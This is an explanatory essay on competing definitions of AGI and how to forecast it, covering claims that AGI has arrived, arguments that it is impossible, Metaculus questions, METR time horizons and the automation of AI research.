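Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are only one of many reasonable choices. Moderate changes to the weights have little effect on GPT-5's score of 57%. Treating storage and retrieval as one ability of nine raises it to 61%, leaving out speed raises it to 60%, and counting memory storage double lowers it to 52%. Only extreme weights, such as counting nothing but knowledge, writing and mathematics, would bring it near 100%. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting of them could put GPT-4 ahead.

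## Opposite verdicts on whether AGI is reached or reachable

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-5 as a little over halfway to AGI. In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI had arrived. In October of that year, two other scholars argued that it is mathematically impossible. These writers disagree somewhat about what AI systems can do, but more about what would count as AGI.

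### The case that AGI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made this case early, in October 2023. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus quotes their claim that leading language models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans". They limited the claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, with a measurable result.

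This definition excludes physical work and tasks whose success nobody can measure, such as comforting a friend. Even with these exclusions, the claim went too far for the models of the time. Marcus objects that they couldn't reliably write a person's biography without making things up, or play chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves. The chess example is partly unfair because hardly any people play that well, but most people who know the rules can avoid illegal moves.

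Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature* when models were much better. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for breadth, meaning abilities in areas as different as mathematics and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each area. They argue that an AGI doesn't have to be perfect or master every task, because no person does, and that it doesn't have to think the way people do or surpass them.

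They use three tiers of evidence rather than a single test. The first tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The third covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third because few people reach it. The evidence for the first tier is strong. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

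Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories and state them confidently. To the objection that models usually wait for a request before acting, they reply that so did the Oracle of Delphi, their example of intelligence without initiative. Models also need far more examples than a child to learn a concept, but Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as an equally strong player who took one. This last reply contradicts Chollet's definition of intelligence, under which the faster learner is more intelligent.

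Their main argument is that we should hold machines to the same standard as people, whom we credit with general intelligence after a conversation or two, without looking inside their heads. But a conversation is better evidence of general intelligence in a person, whose abilities tend to go together, than in a machine. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing long-term memories. So it is reasonable to check more abilities in a machine before calling it general.

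Several philosophers objected to the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues in the comments on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noted that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". If the standard is human tasks, and some of those involve moving around in the world, it isn't biased to ask about them. Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose disability didn't make him less intelligent. His example shows that a mind can be intelligent without much movement, but not whether controlling a body is one of the "cognitive tasks" in their definition.

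Like Ned Block, Tim Maudlin objected that a giant look-up table could give all the right replies without being intelligent. He added that how something came about is also evidence. A quick look at an apple in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples. Engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

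Maudlin's argument works against inferring a human kind of intelligence from output, but it is weaker against most definitions of AGI, which concern only what a system can do. An artificial apple that was just as nourishing and tasted the same would still be food. Maudlin says he would not accept *any* output as sufficient by itself, so his question and the question of whether AI can do people's jobs could permanently have different answers.

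*Turing cycles* (2026) makes the simpler objection that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" for something more demanding, so someone could accept that language models have general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense and still deny that the models outperform people at most paid work. Chen and colleagues make a good case for the generality that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, but a weaker one for "almost all cognitive tasks", since exams and conversations cover only some of what people do with their minds.

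Jensen Huang of Nvidia has claimed twice in 2026 that AGI has been reached, but he defined it only the first time. In March he told Lex Fridman that AI could already build a billion-dollar company, by which he meant that an agent could make a briefly popular app that then "kind of dies away", R&D World reports. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Since a company of humans did build Nvidia, a definition that these agents meet describes something much less than human-level AI.

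Huang made his second statement in September, in a post on X after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the post mentioned Nvidia's hardware and that AI researchers were soon debating the claim. Greg Brockman made a similar statement for OpenAI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

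### Marcus's reply

In May 2023, after talking to Goertzel and Legg, Marcus defined AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Both approved the definition. Reliability is the important addition, because a model that answers nine legal questions brilliantly and invents a court case in the tenth might do better than most people on average, but a law firm couldn't use it the way it uses a junior lawyer.

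The definition doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made it more concrete in a bet they offered Elon Musk. Their tasks included watching a movie and explaining the characters' motives and the plot twists, doing the same with a novel, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The hardest was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature from ordinary language into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

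Marcus also answered the *Nature* article directly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They argue that high scores don't show general intelligence, because developers can train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable after small changes to the questions and stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models weren't reasoning from those inputs.

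They also cite economic evidence, including economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about what AI can do. Companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, and the estimate doesn't describe the models of 2026 or what those models could do if companies used them fully. The studies they cite on how many job tasks AI can perform date from 2023.

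Their best evidence comes from an experiment on judgment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models gave confident answers even when the input included a warning that the evidence was uncertain. This is a shortfall in reliability, and almost every skilled job involves recognizing when you don't know something. The newest models came out after the experiment and may not have the same shortfall.

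Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude more broadly that behavior doesn't reveal intelligence, because very different processes can produce similar behavior. Their example is pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, without anyone concluding that pigeons reason abstractly. But the pigeons' limits also show up in their behavior, since they fail at any other task with the photographs. The example therefore supports testing a wider range of behavior rather than examining the mechanism behind it.

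### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Once a machine passes a test, they say, sceptics decide that the test never mattered, as happened with chess and the Turing test.

Dropping a test is sometimes the right response. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests. It recognized a few common types of question and could do nothing else. Its scores on tests designed for people did not justify calling it as intelligent as an average person. Like Deep Blue in chess, it passed a test while obviously lacking the general ability that the test was supposed to indicate.

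The charge of moving the goalposts is more serious when sceptics add a requirement that no performance could satisfy. Marcus's tasks from the Musk bet test only behavior. For example, a system passes the cooking task by producing the meal. The 2026 reply that he co-wrote also requires that the right processes produce the behavior. It cites Legg and Hutter's definition as part of what AGI has "historically meant", although Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results. Marcus writes that his own goalposts haven't moved. His definition hasn't changed, but the reply's requirement about processes goes beyond it.

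The reply's requirement of autonomy has better historical support. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book included "autonomous self-control", so Chen and colleagues are the ones who depart from it on this point, since they don't require a system to set its own goals. But that definition required only "a reasonable degree" of autonomy and self-understanding, and it didn't mention matching human reliability. Gubrud's 1997 definition was different again. There was no single original definition, so it is hard for either side to prove that the other has changed the standard.

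Marcus, by contrast, accuses companies of lowering the bar. His best example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. He jokes that the iPhone met that standard long ago. He also presents OpenAI's other definition, based on "most economically valuable work", as a retreat from its February 2023 phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but the economic definition came first, in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

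Huang's billion-dollar app is a much clearer case of a low bar. But not everyone at an AI company sets a low bar. Hassabis asks for every cognitive ability people have. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues blame industry leaders for setting the bar too high, by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because those would be profitable. Chen and colleagues have no product to sell, so commercial interest doesn't explain their view.

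Aguilera Briones tested one version of the claim that AGI is here, which holds that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared this claim with several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, psychological abilities or learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions needed evidence about whether AI can replace workers. He did all the scoring himself, so another person might have scored some definitions differently, and the evidence on learning has changed since ARC-AGI-3.

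The example shows how a claim can seem stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues use "a well-educated adult" as their human standard, but they require a system to match that adult across ten abilities, which is far harder than doing so on "many cognitive tasks". Someone who hears the phrase "a well-educated adult" may not notice how little "many cognitive tasks" requires. A fair way to handle both charges is to ask people to write down beforehand what would satisfy them. Marcus has done this better than most, and Huang did it in March, though his criterion was very easy to meet.

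### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

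Some definitions of AGI treat such a result as important evidence, while others hardly register it:

| Definition | What the proof adds |
|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis's tasks | Strong evidence on formal proofs, none on cooking or movies |
| Chen and colleagues' three tiers | Evidence for the top tier, which they don't require |
| Legg's "full AGI" | An exceptional achievement, in one field |
| Hassabis's AGI | Little, because Riemann had already supplied the hypothesis |
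| Legg's "minimal AGI" | Nothing, because typical people can't do this |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics |
| Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence | Progress on one profession out of "most" |
| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | One task fewer on a list that includes wiring a house |
| OpenAI's charter | Very little, because mathematical research is a tiny share of paid work |
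| Bostrom's 1998 superintelligence | Evidence about one field out of "practically every field" |

The proof bears on the task Marcus and Davis considered the hardest on their list, which was to turn any proof in the literature into a form a computer can check. Writing a proof of this size in such a form is at least close to converting an existing one. One success can't establish that a system could do this for *any* proof, but it would be odd if a system capable of this usually failed at much shorter ones. Anyone who treated the task as an upper limit on what AGI must do should now be less confident that AGI is far away.

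The result also weakens one argument in the reply to *Nature*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty, which isn't true of the Riemann hypothesis. They also cited Terence Tao's view that the Erdős solutions mostly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. Something similar may be true of this result, but much human mathematics also recombines existing techniques, so this doesn't distinguish the AI from human mathematicians.

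The proof can't show breadth. If a program built only for number theory had found it, that program would be more impressive than Deep Blue but just as narrow. The case for Claude's generality is that it also writes software and answers legal questions, and this case would be about as good if the Riemann hypothesis were still open. Alpöge's early guidance also matters for definitions that require a machine to work "unaided" or to be "highly autonomous".

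### The argument that machines can't learn to be human-like

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, reach the opposite verdict from Chen and colleagues. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a computer could carry it out in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can produce such a system in practice by training it on data, because the learning problem would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

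They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She draws pairs of a situation and a human response to it, and has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds roughly as people would. To make this exact, they encode situations and behaviors as strings of 0s and 1s. With at least a small probability, her method must produce a program *A* that satisfies:

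Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- *s* is a situation drawn at random, and *n* is the length of its description.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviors a human might show in that situation.
- |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behavior at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

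If there are ten possible behaviors and two of them are human-like, chance is 20%. For situations 100 bits long, a margin of 1/n² is one in 10,000, so a program that was right 20.01% of the time would be good enough. The method would also need to succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose these weak requirements. They reason that if meeting even these is infeasible, building a truly human-like system must be harder still.

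Their proof uses a second problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to say which. This sounds easy, but a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is intractable, meaning that the work grows explosively as the strings get longer. The proof then goes like this:

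1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves her learning problem.
2. Give the method samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method must sooner or later find one that beats chance. If none exists, it can't. So the best program's score gives the answer.
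5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Dr. Ingenia's fast method therefore can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of AGI's inevitability are false, and that any system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy". However impressive it seems, they write, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single abilities such as language or reasoning, so engineers couldn't get around the problem by building a mind one part at a time.

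Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior. The proof gives it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. A method that learns human behavior well might fail on those samples, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows that no method can quickly learn *every* such pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

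Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behavior contains patterns that are practically impossible to learn. A computer can easily generate such a pattern by scrambling data with a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output. But human behavior is a very particular pattern. When people play chess, for example, they nearly always follow the rules, which excludes most sequences of moves.

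Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. Every step of the proof still holds if "AGI" is replaced with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labeled photographs, yet computers learned to do that in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivially easy.

Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has. The repair would also have to account for the built-in assumptions that make each learning method better at some problems than others. Image-recognition networks, for instance, have a structure that suits natural images, and some other structure might suit human behavior. Another approach would be to find some part of human behavior that is impossible to learn. Encrypting messages with a secret random key would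 qualify, but a machine's failure to predict the encrypted messages would not be evidence about its intelligence, because other people can't predict them either.

This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. The success of language models also counts against it, since they predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and the proof set the bar only slightly above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their result is about what happens as situations become more complex, so success on simple ones doesn't count. That is true of the mathematics, but they would still need to show that human behavior is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy has shown that the proof fails, but he doesn't claim that AGI is learnable, and nobody has proved that it is.

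The target is also a problem, because Van Rooij and colleagues ask for a machine that behaves *like* people, while most definitions of AGI ask for one that performs as *well* as people. Chess programs don't play much like humans, which is partly why they win. Imitating mathematicians would not have been enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since no mathematician had proved it. Even a sound proof that machines can't learn to imitate us would leave open whether they could do our jobs.

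Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They claim that people and the processes behind intelligence are complex systems whose behavior no model we can make will ever capture. In their view, a machine would have to cope with open-ended surroundings that don't settle into stable averages, so past data is a poor guide to the future. They add that leaked test questions and badly built tests have inflated AI's benchmark scores.

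Leaked answers can't explain the Riemann proof, because there was no answer to leak. But mathematics has fixed rules, so the proof doesn't test Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, which is about messier surroundings. The problem with that claim is that people cope with messy surroundings without an exact model of them. A doctor in a crowded emergency room can't predict how the night will go. If approximate understanding is enough for her, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why it could never be enough for a machine. The complexity of the human brain isn't a sufficient reason unless the machine has to work by modeling a brain.

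### What it means to say that AGI has no absolute definition

*The Relativity of AGI* instead uses mathematics to argue that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. It then lists nine conditions for AGI relative to those choices. Five are core conditions, including breadth, transfer from old tasks to new ones, and robustness to small changes. The other four cover autonomy, tool use, accurate confidence, and obeying constraints.

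How often each task comes up makes a large difference. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of office tasks and 10% of physical ones, and the pass mark for breadth is 90%.

| Mix of tasks | Overall success | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% office, 5% physical | 94.6% | Yes |
| 50% office, 50% physical | 54.5% | No |

The system is the same in both rows. The part of the paper's argument that is correct is that nobody can say whether the system is broad enough without choosing a mix. This is a more exact version of the problem with the word "most" in OpenAI's charter and in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

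The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI, as long as there is at least one task it fails, but its theorem is weaker than that. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, a system that fails none of the tasks in the current mix remains AGI until more than 5% of the mix is replaced with tasks it can't do. Only a system already close to the limit can lose its status through a tiny change, as with any threshold.

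The second major result is that no computer program can certify AGI in general. It relies on Rice's theorem (1953), by which no program can read the code of any possible program and always tell correctly whether that program has a given property of behavior. If AGI is such a property, no certifier can be right about every possible AI system. The paper concludes that a system can't certify itself as AGI this way either, and that plans for AI to improve itself by repeatedly certifying its successors make no sense.

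This rules out a perfect certifier for all systems, but it doesn't prevent anyone from reaching a correct verdict on a particular one. No program can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and ends will stop. People who assess AI normally give it tasks rather than examine its code. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and a system fails 20 out of 1,000 drawn at random from the agreed mix, its true failure rate is extremely unlikely to be above 5%. We approve medicines and license pilots on the same kind of evidence, though it falls short of certainty. An AI system could also improve its successors by testing them this way, without needing a proof about them.

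The theorem can't show that AGI is out of reach, because its proof assumes that at least one possible system is AGI and at least one isn't. If nothing could ever be AGI, certification would be easy, since the right answer would always be no. The paper also calls forecasts of AGI "category errors". That criticism is fair when someone predicts "AGI by 2030" without defining the term, but less fair when a survey question describes the tasks, the human standard and the price, even if it doesn't give an exact mix of tasks.

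### Scaling, and how close the destination is

Many AI researchers doubt that AGI is close but do not believe it is impossible. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

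The question behind this figure was about one route to AGI, though people sometimes cite the figure as if three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was unreachable. A respondent could expect AGI within ten years and still answer "very unlikely" because they expected it to need a new idea. It also isn't obvious what counts as scaling a current approach. The models of late 2026 owe a lot to more computing power, but also to training that teaches them to reason at length before answering, which was quite new when the survey came out. If one of these models turned out to be AGI, the 76% could reasonably argue about whether they had been wrong. They would first have to agree that the model was AGI, and the question's wording doesn't help settle that.

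In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a vaguely described destination, where the vagueness matters more as one gets closer. Someone flying from Sydney to London doesn't need an address to choose the right plane. After landing, they need a more precise destination, and two passengers can disagree about whether they have arrived because one was going to the city and the other to a particular house.

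Legg expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. When minimal AGI seemed forty years away, confusing the two would have put a forecast off by about a tenth, much less than the uncertainty in any forecast. Legg now thinks minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028, little more than a year from now, so the gap between the two is several times longer than the wait for minimal AGI.

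## Which definition should anchor a forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive should use a definition that makes clear in advance what would prove the forecast right or wrong. The definition also has to describe something that users of the forecast care about. Because the answer may be decades away, the definition should keep the same meaning as the technology changes.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. A pass mark on a named exam is easy to check, but developers can train for the exam, and within a few years nobody may care who passes. "As intelligent as a person" is closer to what most people want to know and will still make sense in 2060, but two people who bet on it would probably argue over who had won. Forecasters who add details to prevent this tend to take them from the AI research of their own day, and those details soon become outdated.

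### Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" questions

The website Metaculus combines its members' predictions into a single forecast. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the weaker of the site's two main AGI questions, and the stronger one followed seven months later. Our World in Data (2023) quotes the weaker question's description of its four tests as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

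| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU |
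| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT math section, using only images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS, with one answer each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

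A Winograd schema contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the machine has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy. For both questions, a single unified system must pass all four tests, so a developer can't pass by simply joining a game-playing program to a chatbot.

The forecasts moved decades earlier after 2020, then started slipping:

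| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Winter of 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) supplies the weak question's first two dates. The strong question's 2020 date comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that still puts the forecast at about 2033 in early 2026. The winter dates come from Metaculus, with the strong question's taken from its page *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). All these dates are middle estimates with wide ranges. In October 2025, the middle half of the strong forecast ran from 2028 to 2045.

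Between July 2023 and October 2025, the weak forecast moved 21 months later, even though AI improved greatly. The question was still open in October 2025, probably because of the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, never awarded its silver medal and stopped running after 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

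*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the machine has to convince judges that the human is the AI. Metaculus's administrators interpret the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-4.5's success in the 2025 Turing test doesn't obviously count, since its judges were students and paid online participants who had five minutes per conversation.

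The other three criteria look much easier. Models that win medals at mathematics olympiads can handle the SAT, and Winograd schemas stopped being a serious obstacle years ago. *Montezuma's Revenge* is less certain because it demands quick reactions, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the leading models could learn its rules.

The forecast may keep slipping because nobody holds a good enough Turing test. Suppose AI can already pass all four tests, and each year there is a 30% chance that somebody organizes such a Turing test. The chance of a result within two years is then 51%, so the median forecast is about two years away. If a year passes without one, the median is still about two years away. However good AI becomes, the forecast date moves a year later each year that nobody holds the test.

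A credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria could also settle the question, as could a vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. Brockman's September 2026 remark that OpenAI had reached AGI isn't such a statement, because he didn't refer to the four tests.

RAND's review argues that precise criteria probably make the dates on forecasting sites too early, because a narrow target is easier to hit. Precise criteria can also make the dates too late, as the Loebner criterion shows.

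Another Metaculus forecast suggests that members answer these questions independently of one another. In October 2025, they expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weak AGI. Counting from October 2027, that gives July 2030, almost three years before the date for strong AGI. Adding median estimates like this is crude, and only 332 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for strong AGI. Still, the dates seem inconsistent, because a superintelligence should be able to do what the strong AGI question requires, including assembling a model car.

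### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does well on two of the requirements. Governments and charities care about changes of that size, and the definition doesn't mention any technique or test that might become obsolete.

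Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used transformative AI as the target of an influential 2020 forecast. She made the definition more exact by requiring that the software speed up economic growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. She then used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and projected when someone could afford that much. Bostrom's 1998 estimate also started from the brain, but it was of the computing power needed to *run* a human-level system, not to train one.

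Cotra's middle estimate was about 2050. Later analyses that put newer trends into her model give dates around 2030, according to RAND's review. The review mistakenly describes the 2050 estimate as one for AGI. Cotra was forecasting AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and a system could match people at most tasks without doing that, especially if it were expensive.

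Forecasts of transformative AI are hard to check because its arrival would take years to confirm. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in less than three at 30%. One exceptional year could be a recovery from a war or pandemic, so economists would want several before they agreed that growth had permanently accelerated. By then the economy might already have doubled. Cotra's condition about profitable use also means that if governments banned the software, someone would have to estimate how much growth it would have caused.

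A forecast of transformative AI can therefore help a foundation decide what to fund over the next twenty years, but it is a poor trigger for a safety rule that has to take effect before the transformation.

### How long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, offers a milestone that people can check much sooner. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

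A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

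*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A forecaster can predict when METR's time horizon will reach 80 hours and expect METR to publish an answer. But the meaning of the number depends on the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

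The trend in AI time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizon lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

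In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January prediction that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it is hard to say how accurate her forecast was.

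The larger question is how much success on METR's tasks reveals about paid work. Most of the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also compares the models with people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee would be faster. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's internal work, about a ninth of METR's figure.

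Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at 80% reliability. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of the failures may be on tasks that nobody could have done, which would exaggerate the gap, but real jobs are clearly harder for AI than the benchmark. METR's own tests of judgment also suggest this. Its staff didn't consider any of the new evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

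### When AI does AI research

Another candidate is the automation of AI research. Automating it matters more than automating most other single occupations because AI that improves AI could speed up progress toward every other milestone. But it is hard to decide how much automation counts.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were still failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. This failure rate doesn't contradict the announcement because the definition doesn't include a success rate, a serious omission in a milestone that a company judges for itself.

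Anthropic's threshold is more exact. It requires progress to be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible for the difference (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

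Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling research labor. Cotra reasons that better software is only one source of progress, alongside greater computing power, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. She raises this estimate to perhaps ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

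Even a tenfold boost isn't full automation. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Full automation might not lead to an intelligence explosion either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because experiments might still need more computing power than companies have. A forecaster should therefore give separate dates for the doubling, full automation and superintelligence.

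These dates are also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if a milestone like this is precise and important, people outside the company may have to take someone's word that it has been reached.

### What RAND's review found

RAND's review covers eight definitions used in forecasting. Besides those based on work, human mental abilities and transformative effects, it includes definitions based on autonomous pursuit of goals, self-improvement and the automation of science. The most demanding standard for mental work is "top human-expert dominating AI", which must match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

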